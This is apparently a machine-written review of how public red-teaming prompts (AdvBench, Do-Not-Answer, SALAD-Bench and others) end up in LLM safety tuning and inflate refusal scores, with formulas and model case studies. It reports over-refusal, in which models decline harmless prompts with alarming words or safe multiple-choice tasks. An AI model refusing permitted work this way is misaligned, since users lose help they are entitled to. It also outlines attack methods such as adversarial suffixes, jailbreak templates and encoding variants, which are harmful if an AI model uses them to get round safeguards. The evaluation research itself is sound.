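# Public red-teaming prompts in merged safety benchmarks: training exposure and memorized refusals

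## How the same public prompts come to be used for training and for testing

Safety benchmarks for large language models measure how often a model declines to help with something harmful. They consist mostly of red-teaming prompts, which are requests written to test whether a model will, for example, explain how to forge money or insult an ethnic group. A tester sends the prompts to the model, and a human or a second model judges the replies. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of prompts for which the judge finds the reply harmful or compliant.

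Models refuse harmful requests mainly because of safety tuning, a stage after pretraining in which developers teach the model to refuse them, usually by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding refusals. Safety tuning and testing both need harmful requests, and published red-teaming prompts can be used for either. A model has been exposed to a test prompt if its training data contained that prompt or a close variant. Its refusal may then show only that it learned to refuse that prompt.

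The problem is worst for merged benchmarks such as SALAD-Bench, which pool prompts from several earlier datasets under one set of harm categories. A prompt is recycled if the benchmark took it from an earlier public dataset, and fresh if testers wrote it for that test and it was not public when the developer trained the model.

### Four public prompt sets

The oldest of the widely reused sets was released by Anthropic with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022). It contains 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers, who tried to get Anthropic's models to say something offensive or harmful between November 2021 and June 2022. The records are conversations, mostly of one to four turns. About 50 workers produced some 80 percent of the attacks, and some workers used templates. The stated purpose was to analyze and address harms, and this included training from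 the start. After each turn the worker picked the more harmful of two replies, and Anthropic used comparisons from these attacks to train the preference model that scored replies in its own safety training.

AdvBench has a narrower origin. Zou and colleagues built it for *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on attacks that append an optimized string of characters to a request so that the model complies. The set holds 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce word for word, and 500 harmful behaviors phrased as instructions. They noted that most aligned models would produce none of this if simply asked. Because AdvBench was designed to measure attacks on models that already refused its requests, the refusal rate without an attack starts close to 100%. It became a standard benchmark anyway, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer*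 (Solanke, 2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, lists more than 2,600 citations for it.

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains 939 questions in five risk areas and twelve types of harm. The researchers wanted a cheap public test of safeguards, since companies kept their own collections of harmful prompts private. GPT-4 drafted the questions. Because it tended to refuse the task, the researchers gave it an invented chat history in which it had already begun to cooperate. They then sharpened or dropped questions that had an innocent reading. The questions range from illegal activities (132 questions) to cases where the user merely treats the chatbot as a human being (50).

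A year later, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) assembled 510 harmful behaviors, 110 of them with an image, to compare attacks and defenses on equal terms, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defenses. The researchers wrote the behaviors by hand from a summary of four companies' usage policies, but they modeled the 200 "standard" ones on existing sets, including AdvBench, so a good part of HarmBench is new text that follows an old pattern. To keep test prompts out of training, HarmBench sets aside 410 behaviors for testing and forbids developers of attacks and defenses to tune on those or on semantically identical ones, though compliance is voluntary.

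New safety prompt sets are now normally built from older ones. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 from 2024 took some or all of their content from older data, compared with 10 of the 43 from 2023. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tests models in Somali with translations of 50 HarmBench and 50 AdvBench prompts. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) draws its harmful queries from Do-Not-Answer and other benchmarks, and also from data released for safety tuning, so prompts released for training are also reused for testing. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), however, started *SORRY-Bench* from ten earlier datasets but wrote or altered so many instructions that only 26 of the 440 exactly match an earlier one.

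### Routes of exposure

Röttger and colleagues classed 112 of the 144 datasets as made for evaluation only, but the way they are distributed doesn't prevent anyone from training on them. All are free to download, and the most common license, the MIT License, permits practically any use.

The simplest way for public prompts to enter training is direct use in safety tuning. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) describes a training method that uses 500 harmful requests, 250 from AdvBench and 250 from a dataset called HH-Inst, and is tested on HarmBench. The researchers found no duplicate prompts between AdvBench and HarmBench, but they did find requests with related aims, and they do not claim that the two datasets are fully independent in meaning. Some overlap in aims is expected, given how HarmBench's standard behaviors were created.

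Derived datasets make the link harder to see. Röttger and colleagues note that a set called QHarm comes entirely from an Anthropic harmlessness dataset, so a developer can train on Anthropic's data without ever using Anthropic's own files. The link is weaker when developers borrow a benchmark's risk categories but write new prompts. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open model with 65 billion parameters, reports that six annotators wrote about 1,200 new harmful prompts under risk categories adapted from a 2023 taxonomy, apparently that of Do-Not-Answer, and that the developers then added open safety datasets. Prompts written this way still prepare a model for the kind of question the benchmark contains.

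Web text in pretraining is a third possibility, because the prompt sets are posted on public code and data sites and quoted in papers. Developers try to filter out test items, but most filters look for matching strings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the open training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates" of reasoning and coding problems, meaning items with the same content in other words. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates found. The study did not cover safety prompts, so it suggests only that filters might miss reworded copies of those too. Exposure through web pages may also affect a model differently from safety tuning. A harmful request quoted on a page may not be followed by a refusal, so a model could become familiar with the wording without learning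 to decline.

Anyone who tests a hosted model sends the prompts to its developer's servers, which can log them. There is little published evidence that developers then train on these prompts. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an evaluation on roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT's production traffic, which shows that logged prompts are used in safety work, but not that outside testers' prompts are used in training.

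Finally, developers can create synthetic training data that resembles known prompts, whether deliberately or by accident. Of the 102 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review that appeared from 2023 on, 21 consist entirely of model-written items, most often by some version of GPT-3.5. One such set of 200 harmful questions resembles a hand-written benchmark. Two teams that ask similar models for "harmful questions" will probably get overlapping results, and string filters will not detect the overlap.

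### Three kinds of refusal

Exposure matters because a model can decline the same request for different reasons. A memorized refusal depends on training on that prompt or a near copy. In a cue-based refusal the trigger is alarming words or typical phrasing, whether or not the model has met the prompt before. A generalizing refusal holds across unseen prompts and wordings that ask for the same harm. They make different predictions once the tester changes the prompt:

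| Kind of refusal | Original prompt | Rewording with the same aim | Fresh request in the same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Declines | Complies, unless the rewording stays close to the original | Complies |
| Cue-based | Declines | Declines while the alarming words remain, complies once they are gone | Declines an alarming wording, complies with a plain one |
| Generalizing | Declines | Declines | Declines |

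The problem with recycled prompts is that a high refusal rate on them is consistent with every row, because the entries in the original-prompt column are all the same. A harmless question with alarming words, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", helps to separate the lower two rows, because a model that reacts to cues will refuse it too.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took base models with no earlier instruction training and tuned them on 1,024 ordinary instructions plus 256 safety examples from a dataset other than AdvBench. When the refusals in those examples had the usual format, an apology followed by a reason, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2 percent of AdvBench and answered 39 percent of the harmless look-alikes in XSTest, a test of exaggerated caution. When they removed the apology and kept the reason, compliance on AdvBench stayed at 2 percent, but the model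 answered 71 percent of the look-alikes. A model can therefore refuse 98 percent of AdvBench without being trained on it, and that refusal rate is almost no evidence of whether the model understands what it is declining.

*Intent Laundering* (2026) reports that AdvBench and HarmBench overuse alarming words and contain many near-duplicates, which makes it easy for models to rely on surface cues. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reviews several studies in which surface words triggered refusals, one of which traces the effect to the model's attention fixing on harmful words. Some developers now train models to avoid such refusals. The training method in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes 18 types of harmless prompts that contain words usually found in harmful requests, among them figures of speech, satire and historical discussion. A guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or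 responses as safe or unsafe, first filters out any prompts that are harmful after all.

Memorization and reaction to cues are not sharply separate, though. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of safety-tuning prompts and keep the rest. A training request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. A model with its safeguards removed refused under 4 percent of these harmless remainders before tuning, and 71 percent after tuning on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data. When the remainders were paraphrased in three steps, each further from the original, the tuned model refused 71, 64 and 45 percent. Refusals became less frequent as the wording moved away from the training text, with no clear cutoff. A test with light rewordings will therefore catch less memorization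 than a test with heavy ones.

### The old-new gap and the comparison between models

The simplest measure sets recycled prompts against fresh ones in the same harm category. If R_old is a model's refusal rate on the recycled prompts and R_new its rate on the fresh ones, the old-new gap is

G = R_old − R_new.

A positive gap is what memorization would produce. It is also what a harder fresh set would produce, and G alone cannot tell them apart. A second model helps, one that did not see the old prompts. Subtracting its gap gives

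D = G_exposed − G_unexposed.

In a hypothetical example, the exposed model declines 98 percent of the old prompts and 80 percent of the fresh ones, a gap of 18 points. The unexposed model declines 90 and 78 percent, a gap of 12 points. D, the difference between the two gaps, is therefore 6 points. Looking only at the exposed model would overstate the effect as 18 points, because the unexposed model also has a 12-point gap.

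Comparing the models first gives the same D. The exposed model scores 8 points higher on the old prompts (98 against 90) and 2 points higher on the fresh ones (80 against 78), a difference of 6. Subtracting the 2 points involves a judgement. It is right if they reflect an unrelated advantage of the exposed model, such as more safety tuning overall, but they may equally be a real benefit of training on the old prompts that spread to similar requests. D removes them in both cases, so it measures how much larger the effect of exposure is on the old prompts than on the fresh ones.

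Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the half the model had seen and by 9 on the other, so D was 8. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. D would be roughly zero there, but the score would overstate general reasoning by about 20 points, since a related test showed no gain. If refusal training spreads in the same way, comparing old prompts with new ones in the same style will miss part of the inflation.

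D is a practical substitute for a stricter comparison. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) define memorization of a text as a model's expected performance on the text when its training data included it, minus its expected performance when the data did not. To estimate this for each of three datasets, they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Doing the same with commercial chat models would be too expensive, so researchers must instead fine-tune one copy of a model and not another, or find existing models that differ in exposure and hope that they differ in little else.

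Finding an unexposed model is the weak point, because almost any developer may have used AdvBench and few publish their safety-tuning data. If the comparison model has also seen the old prompts, D shrinks toward zero. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), a method for detecting inflated scores on capability tests, uses 20 reference models so that it doesn't depend on any single one being unexposed. It scores these models on the original benchmark and on a second one, fits a curve that predicts the first score from the second, and measures how far a suspect model lies above the curve. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60 percent on the second benchmark, which predicts 37 percent on the original. It actually scores 72 percent, an excess of 35 points. Contaminated reference models make the test more likely to understate contamination, as they would with D. The second benchmark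 can be a rewording of the original or a set of new items, so the method can distinguish between kinds of contamination.

### What else can differ between old and fresh prompts

The obvious alternative explanation is a difference in difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues warn that if raw scores are compared, even a slightly harder reference set would look like contamination. The risk is especially high with AdvBench, because models refused its requests from the beginning. Kim and Kim's Llama model that complied with 2 percent of AdvBench had an unsafe-response score of 25 percent on HarmBench and 27 percent on SORRY-Bench. The test conditions were not identical, but both scores were more than 20 points above the AdvBench figure even though the tuning recipe had not singled out any of the three sets.

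A fresh prompt set may also differ from an older one in phrasing, explicitness and length. Xie and colleagues point out that every AdvBench instruction is a command, and they cite evidence that turning a command into a question can change how often a model refuses. A fresh set of polite questions would therefore differ from AdvBench in grammar as well as in age. HarmBench includes 100 "contextual" behaviors, in which a passage of background precedes the request, and attacks succeed on these considerably more often than on its other behaviors. Longer prompts often contain more specific requests, so length, difficulty and explicitness tend to be correlated and are hard to separate afterward.

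A model can score differently on an old test set and a fresh one because the mix of harms differs, even if its behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a model declines 99 percent of fraud requests and 60 percent of requests for legal advice. It scores 95 percent on an old set with nine fraud prompts for every legal one, but just under 80 percent on a fresh set with equal numbers. Real datasets are also unbalanced. In the ten that Xie and colleagues examined, self-harm was less than a third as common as fraud. Refusal rates also vary by category, and nearly every model they tested refused most harassment requests, while most answered legal questions. Comparing scores within each category solves the problem only if the categories are sound. AdvBench has no category labels, so *SomaliBench Eval* sorted the AdvBench prompts by keyword and spot-checked the result.

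Papers also differ in how they score replies. Wang and colleagues count a reply as safe if it declines, disputes the premise, or gives general advice with a suitable disclaimer. Xie and colleagues count a reply as a refusal unless it contains substantial help with the request, even if it opens with "Sure". Xue and colleagues search for phrases such as "I cannot". Mazeika and colleagues found that with phrase matching, changing the maximum reply length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30 percent. OpenAI's newer safe-completion training adds to the problem by rewarding replies that help as far as safety allows. A model can then refuse less often without doing more harm, so its refusal rate is no longer simply 100 percent minus the attack success rate. Solanke finds the same inconsistency across the field, with one metric name used for quite different measurements.

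D cancels these differences only where they affect both models equally. If the unexposed model is more sensitive to politeness or long prompts, its gap is a poor estimate of the gap the exposed model would have had without exposure.

### Rates close to 0 or 100 percent

Differences in percentage points also mislead near the ends of the scale. A model that already declines 99 percent of the old prompts can gain at most one point from further training on them, however well that training works. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in their memorization scores, which peaked for texts of intermediate difficulty. Scores were low for easy texts, which models predicted well even without training on them, and for the hardest texts, which models failed to learn even when trained on them. A set of prompts that nearly every model refuses is therefore poorly suited to detecting exposure.

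Using odds corrects for some of this. The odds of refusal are refusals divided by non-refusals, so 98 percent gives 49 and 80 percent gives 4. Dividing the odds on old prompts by the odds on fresh ones gives an odds ratio, the counterpart of G. In the invented example it is 12.3 for the exposed model and 2.5 for the unexposed one, and the first is 4.8 times the second. The two scales can also give opposite results. If the unexposed model instead refused 90 percent of old prompts and 60 percent of fresh ones, and the exposed model stayed at 98 and 80, the gap would be 30 points for the unexposed model and 18 for the exposed one. D would be −12, and exposure would seem to have narrowed the gap. But the odds ratio would be about twice as high for the exposed model, at 12.3 compared with 6. Neither scale is the correct one, and a conclusion that holds on only one of them depends on where the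 rates happened to lie.

Odds ratios are unstable when refusal rates are close to 100 percent, which is where they are most needed. With 100 prompts, one additional refusal takes the rate from 98 to 99 percent and the odds from 49 to 99, and at 100 percent the odds have no finite value. A large odds ratio in this range may therefore depend on two or three replies, and readers can't tell without the underlying counts.

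## What SALAD-Bench takes from earlier datasets

How far exposure can distort a merged benchmark depends first on how much of the benchmark is recycled, and Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) published those numbers in *SALAD-Bench*. They objected that many earlier safety benchmarks covered only narrow kinds of harm, and that modern models already handled the questions in them safely about 99 percent of the time, but they still reused several thousand of those questions. Their base set has 21,318 questions, and from it they derived smaller subsets for testing attacks and defenses.

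### Building the base set

The researchers first collected questions from seven earlier publications, including those that introduced AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and Anthropic's red-teaming data. They then generated more with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had fine-tuned on about 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, because GPT models normally refuse to write such questions. They asked the tuned model, one category at a time, for detailed questions about methods and tools, and told it to leave out questions about causes. They describe the 500 pairs only as "collected". If some came from the public sets, the new questions may have inherited their topics and phrasing.

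The team then removed duplicates. They used Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, to catch questions with the same content in different words. A hashing method grouped similar questions so that the team did not have to compare every pair. Removing duplicates helps when comparing old and new questions, since few generated questions should be close copies of the recycled ones that remain. But when a generated question duplicated a public one and the generated version was kept, a request with public content now counts as new.

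A reward model from SafeRLHF, an earlier safety-tuning project, then scored each question for harmfulness, and the team dropped those below a set threshold. Three open-weight models sorted the remaining questions into categories, and the team kept a label only if all three agreed. Four authors checked a sample of 458 questions and found that 96.7 percent were unsafe and 94.3 percent were in the right category.

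SALAD-Bench reports 66 categories with at least 200 questions each, but its table lists 65, and at least ten of those have fewer than 200. Trade affairs has 86 questions, labor issues has 114, and theft has 964. The total score appears to weight every question equally, in which case theft counts about eleven times as much as trade affairs.

### The count per source

Li and colleagues give these totals for the base set:

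| Source | Questions | Share of base set |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 15,433 | 72.4% |
| HH-harmless | 4,184 | 19.6% |
| HH-red-team | 659 | 3.1% |
| AdvBench | 359 | 1.7% |
| Multilingual | 230 | 1.1% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 189 | 0.9% |
| ToxicChat | 129 | 0.6% |
| Do Anything Now | 93 | 0.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 42 | 0.2% |

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer are well known, but together they supply only 548 of SALAD-Bench's questions, or 2.6 percent. At their full listed sizes, about 1,100 and 900 items, they could have supplied nearly a tenth. SALAD-Bench kept about 72 percent of AdvBench's 500 instructions (assuming that none of the 359 questions taken from AdvBench came from its other half, the harmful strings), but only 20 percent of Do-Not-Answer. The harmfulness filter is a likely reason for the difference, because Do-Not-Answer contains many mild questions, but SALAD-Bench reports only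 final counts and not the losses at each step.

Most of the recycled questions seem to come from Anthropic. "HH" usually stands for the company's "helpful and harmless" data, and the only Anthropic dataset the paper cites as a source is the one by Ganguli and colleagues. If "HH" does refer to Anthropic's data, that data accounts for 4,843 questions, which is 23 percent of the benchmark and 82 percent of the recycled questions. When assessing exposure in SALAD-Bench, it therefore makes sense to check whether a model was trained on Anthropic's data before checking for AdvBench.

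### The largest possible effect on the total score

SALAD-Bench reports a safety rate, the share of replies that a judge model labels safe, which equals 100 percent minus the attack success rate. Let w be the share of questions to which a model has been exposed, and suppose exposure raises the safety rate on those questions by d points. The total score then rises by w × d. Since d cannot exceed 100, exposure can add at most 2.6 points for AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer together, and at most 27.6 points for all the public sources. These maximums require a model that would answer every recycled question harmfully without exposure and safely with it.

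The score itself allows a tighter limit. Assume that without exposure the model would have done equally well on recycled and generated questions. The inflation is then the total score S minus the safety rate on the generated questions. It is largest when the model handles every recycled question safely, so that all its failures fall on the generated ones. That gives

largest inflation = (100 − S) × w / (1 − w).

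For five of the 36 models in the paper, the limits in percentage points are:

| Model | Safety rate | Limit, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer | Limit, all public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 99.8 | under 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 1.2 | 17.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 44.5 | 1.5 | 21.2 |

The large figures at the bottom are only formal limits. To reach its limit, Vicuna-7B would have to respond safely to all 5,885 recycled questions but only 23 percent of the generated ones, which is hard to believe. For the stronger models, the effect is small in absolute terms but could still change the rankings. Fifteen of the 36 models score between 93 and 97 percent, so two points would be enough to reorder them.

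The limit rests on the assumption that the recycled and generated questions are equally difficult. If the recycled questions are easier for every model, as the 99 percent figure for older benchmarks suggests, part of any gap comes from difficulty rather than exposure, and the true inflation is smaller. If they are harder, the inflation could be larger, up to w × d. The formula also leaves out any benefit of exposure that spreads to the generated questions, as happened in Spiesberger and colleagues' reasoning test.

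The value of w has also changed over time. Models trained before the benchmark appeared in February 2024 had not seen its generated questions. Developers have since been able to train on them, so the exposed share for a current model could be anything up to 100 percent. The calculation above is therefore sound for the 2024 results but can't be assumed to hold for newer models. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still uses the benchmark as a comparison for a new test whose prompts are all machine-written.

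Measurement error is also a problem at this scale. The judge model, MD-Judge, classified 95.2 percent of replies correctly in a test on base-set questions, so its error rate of almost 5 percent is larger than GPT-4's 2.5-point limit. If the errors were more common on one kind of question, they could produce or hide a gap of that size.

AdvBench's share of the questions probably varies widely between categories. The ten older datasets that Xie and colleagues examined lean toward hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, so SALAD-Bench's 332 questions on cyber attacks are more likely to include AdvBench material than its 86 on trade affairs. If 100 of the 332 came from AdvBench, they could change that category's score by up to 30 points, but the total by at most half a point. Readers who rely on category scores therefore have more reason to worry than those who look only at the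 total.

### Comparing old and generated questions within a category

To publish the counts, the researchers must have recorded where each question came from. With that record and the category labels, a tester could compute the old-new gap within one category, such as financial fraud, so that the questions differ in origin but share a type of harm. The tester could then compute D, the difference between the gaps of two models with different exposure.

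A single category is too small for this to work well. With 300 questions, an average share of recycled questions and safety rates near 95 percent, the margin of error on the gap is about ±5.5 points. Averaging the gaps over all categories reduces the margin to below one point if the recycled questions are spread evenly. With AdvBench's 359 questions alone, the margin would be a little over two points.

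Even with unlimited data, a gap in safety rates between the generated and recycled prompts could come from style. One model wrote all the generated prompts from one template, while the recycled ones come from crowdworkers, researchers, real users and other models. The template asks for questions, whereas AdvBench consists of commands. When Xie and colleagues rewrote their own commands as questions, six of eight models complied less often, by up to 13 points, and the other two complied more often, by 2 points. Question form would therefore tend to raise the safety rate on the generated prompts, which could hide an effect of exposure.

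The harmfulness filter removes mild questions from both groups, which makes them more alike, as a comparison requires. But a reward model probably gives high scores to questions that sound harmful, so both groups would contain many alarming words. A model that refuses in response to such words would decline nearly everything in either group, and safety rates would be too close to 100 percent to reveal any effect of exposure.

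Li and colleagues report safety rates by domain, task and category, but neither they nor the *SALAD-Bench* project page breaks the rates down by source. The closest available comparison is in a table of attacks on Llama-2-7B. Without any attack, the model gave harmful replies to none of 50 AdvBench prompts and to 1.5 percent of a set of base questions, apparently the 200 behind the defense subset, which would mean three harmful replies. A model with a true failure rate of 1.5 percent would answer 50 prompts without a failure almost half the time, so the difference is not evidence of exposure. The 200 questions may also include some recycled from earlier datasets.

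The order often reversed under attack. When the team tried 20 ready-made adversarial suffixes on each prompt, at least one succeeded on 94 percent of the AdvBench prompts and on 42 percent of the base questions. This isn't evidence against memorized refusals, because the researchers had chosen the 200 questions for their resistance to attack, and because the suffixes came from earlier work on a method first developed with AdvBench.

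### What the subsets keep and drop

To build its attack-enhanced subset, SALAD-Bench put every base question to all the models it tested and computed the share that refused. It kept the questions with a refusal rate below 40 percent and a random selection of those between 40 and 60 percent, about 4,000 in all. It combined these with jailbreak templates, adversarial suffixes and automated rewriting to get about 240,000 attack prompts, then kept the 5,000 that drew harmful replies from the most models.

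If most of the models had memorized refusals to a recycled question, its high refusal rate would have removed it at the first step, so the attack-enhanced subset should contain few such questions. Scores on this subset are far lower, with GPT-4 falling from 93.5 to 80.3 percent and Gemini Pro from 88.3 to 20.0. The drop doesn't show how much of the base score came from memorization, because the questions are different, attacks surround them, and the researchers selected the final 5,000 because models including these two had failed on them. A model with no training exposure would also have scored much lower.

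For the defense-enhanced subset, by contrast, the researchers kept the roughly 2,000 questions with the highest refusal rates, attacked them, and retained the 200 on which the fewest attack methods succeeded. They then added the most effective defensive prompt to each. Selecting for high refusal rates should pick up memorized refusals, along with refusals of requests so blatant that any safety-tuned model would decline. Selecting for resistance to attacks may then remove some of the memorized ones, because attacks change the wording.

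Li and colleagues do not report the sources of the subset's questions, but the source record would make it easy to check whether the selection favored recycled ones. A random draw of 200 base questions would contain about 55 recycled questions, three or four of them from AdvBench. If the subset held 80 recycled questions, or 30 from AdvBench, the selection would clearly have favored old material. Blatant wording could still explain that preference, so one would have to compare old and generated questions of similar bluntness.

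Both selections rest on a crude measure of refusal. The team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of several dozen phrases, including "illegal" and "As an AI". A reply that explained a crime in full and added that it was illegal would count as a refusal. In the researchers' comparison of judges, keyword matching did very poorly on base questions, with an F1 score of 0.06 compared with 0.82 for MD-Judge. F1 measures how accurately a judge finds unsafe replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging over many models reduces the noise, but some questions surely ended up in the wrong subset.

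Another subset, of about 4,000 multiple-choice items, bears more directly on cue-based refusals. Each item contains a harmful question with several possible answers, and the model must pick either the safe or the unsafe ones. Picking the safe answers is harmless, yet Llama-2-13B refused to do it 63 percent of the time and Claude 2 refused 36 percent of the time. The models seem to have reacted to the harmful question inside the task, possibly to its vocabulary or, for questions reused from earlier datasets, to text memorized in training. Only results broken down by source dataset could separate these two explanations.

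### SORRY-Bench and JailbreakBench

SORRY-Bench contains less recycled text. Its nine collectors had 3,656 sorted prompts from older datasets and wrote new ones where a category ran short. Exact matches are rare, but Xie and colleagues also measured partial overlap by dividing the number of words two prompts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. By this measure, 75 of the 440 instructions, or 17 percent, overlap by more than 80 percent with an older prompt. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 complied with 25 percent of the instructions. If the 75 overlapping instructions count as exposed, the formula limits the inflation for that model to about 5 points.

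The same version of GPT-4 gave harmful replies to 6.5 percent of SALAD-Bench, 18.5 points lower than on SORRY-Bench. Recycled questions could account for at most 2.5 points of that difference, assuming equal difficulty. The rest must come from other differences, such as SORRY-Bench's many requests for legal or medical advice and its stricter scoring. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing the benchmarks directly, and the order is reversed for Vicuna-13B, which gave harmful replies to 32 percent of SORRY-Bench and 54 percent of SALAD-Bench.

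Xie and colleagues also list contamination as a limitation of SORRY-Bench. Future developers may accidentally train on the dataset, and their models may then overfit to it. The researchers are unsure whether this will become as serious for safety benchmarks as it is for capability benchmarks, and they suggest a private split as a remedy. They do not discuss whether models had already seen the prompts that SORRY-Bench reuses. Access to the dataset is restricted, mainly to prevent misuse, and this should also keep it out of some web crawls, but a developer with permission could still train on it.

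*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the missing comparison. It contains 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, each with a public source label. Eighteen come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench or the 2023 competition that preceded it, and 55 are original. The researchers compared the success of three attacks across these sources and found it "relatively consistent". Where it differed, it was often somewhat lower on the original behaviors.

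Memorized refusals should produce the opposite pattern, but this result is weak evidence against them. The researchers attribute the differences to the uneven mix of categories, since older datasets contain many prompts about hacking and few about government decision-making. The groups are also small. With success rates near 50 percent, a comparison of 18 behaviors with 55 has a margin of error of about 27 points, so it could miss even a large effect. All three attacks also alter the prompt. One has another model rewrite the request, so the published wording may never reach the model under test. Refusal rates by source, with no attack, would have been more informative.

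Chao and colleagues report signs that attack text becomes less effective after it is published. A once-popular jailbreak template failed on every behavior with Llama-2 and both GPT models, and they think OpenAI had probably patched it because of its popularity. After they released their own attack prompts, the success rate of one method on the GPT models fell to about 5 percent, and they infer that safety patches caused this drop too. Both cases involve the text added around a request, not the request itself. They did not see the release as a risk to the benchmark, however, and they recommend their collection of successful attacks as a first dataset for training models to resist such attacks.

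## Which open training sets contain benchmark prompts

The source counts for SALAD-Bench show where its prompts came from, but not whether a given model was trained on them. Outsiders can check that only if developers publish their tuning data or at least list its sources. A few developers now do, and some of them trained a model on the same public prompt sets they later used to test it.

### K2-V2

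*K2-V2* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter language model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its developers call it "360-open" because they released the training data and training history as well as the weights. For safety tuning, they took harmful questions from four public sets, AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer, Aya Red-Teaming and Forbidden Questions. They used a red-teaming tool to make variants, for example by translating the questions, converting them to Morse code or putting a known jailbreak text in front. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B generated most of the answers in the fine-tuning data. The developers don't say how many questions came from each set.

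K2-V2's developers tested the model with a framework called Libra-Eval, drawing 200 prompts from each of 72 safety datasets. They report 14,700 prompts in total, but 72 times 200 is 14,400, so one of the figures must be slightly off. The model gave the desired response to 12,702 prompts, or 86.41 percent. Do-Not-Answer was one of the datasets, so the developers used the same public set for training and testing. AdvBench was probably included too. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists 57 tasks in an earlier version of the framework, including 520 prompts from AdvBench, 400 from HarmBench, and the full Do-Not-Answer and Anthropic red-teaming sets. Many of the framework's authors worked at the university that built K2-V2, and four had also written Do-Not-Answer, which may help explain the overlap.

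The developers report that they removed duplicates from their main fine-tuning data by substring matching and "decontaminated" the questions against evaluation benchmarks, but they name neither the benchmarks nor the decontamination method. Do-Not-Answer is still listed as a source, so the filter probably did not remove all the questions taken from it. The filter may have covered only benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and coding, or it may have removed the plain questions and missed the translated or encoded ones. The fine-tuning dataset, TxT360-3efforts, is public, so anyone could search it to find out.

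Do-Not-Answer's 200 prompts make up 1.4 percent of the suite, so even complete exposure to them could inflate the overall score by at most 1.4 points. The limit is higher if tests derived from Do-Not-Answer also count. The 2024 version of Libra-Eval has two variants of Do-Not-Answer and ten attack tasks of almost identical size, at least one of which wraps jailbreak templates around Do-Not-Answer questions. If the K2-V2 suite included Do-Not-Answer and all twelve of these tests, and they all drew on the same questions, they would make up nearly 18 percent of it.

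K2-V2 scored only 0.11 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound risky, which suggests that it refused about nine out of ten. It scored 0.41 on a harmless variant of Do-Not-Answer, but this figure is less certain because Li, Han and colleagues label that variant as adversarial. After reading the replies, the developers concluded that the model sometimes reacts to superficial wording. It must have scored at least 0.8 on the plain Do-Not-Answer questions, because every dataset on which it scored lower tested over-refusal, jailbreaks or the extraction of hidden instructions. Low scores on harmless prompts combined with a high score on plainly harmful ones are typical of cue-based refusal. Training on public prompts may have encouraged this, but a model can learn to refuse this way from any set of alarming requests.

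### K2 Chat, the predecessor

*LLM360 K2*, the report on the previous model in the series, gives more of the missing counts. Do-Not-Answer was already in the fine-tuning data for the general chat model, which was built before the safety tuning. The text lists 2,700 samples and a table lists 1,839. Both exceed the 939 original questions, so the data must contain extra questions or several answers to the same one. The later safety tuning added all 38,961 of Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and 44,849 entries from a related Anthropic harmlessness dataset.

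AdvBench requests appear in the training data as examples within one type of attack prompt. Each of these prompts shows the model three harmful questions with harmful answers, picked at random from AdvBench, and then asks a different harmful question, which the model learns to refuse. The model therefore sees AdvBench requests during training, but they are followed by compliance rather than refusal.

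The developers tested the model on Do-Not-Answer, AdvBench and HarmBench before and after safety tuning. Their training sources do not include HarmBench. The last column gives the odds of a safe reply after tuning divided by the odds before.

| Test | Documented exposure | Safe replies before (%) | Safe replies after (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer | Yes, from the general chat stage | 67.9 | 87.7 | 3.3 |
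| AdvBench | Yes, inside attack prompts | 52.1 | 81.7 | 4.1 |
| HarmBench | None listed | 20.5 | 63.5 | 6.7 |

HarmBench gained the most, in both percentage points and odds, although it should have gained the least if exposure were the main reason for the improvement. The comparison is rough because HarmBench started much lower and many of its behaviors follow the pattern of AdvBench. Still, most of the gain on HarmBench must have come from something other than training on its exact prompts, unless they were in the data without being listed.

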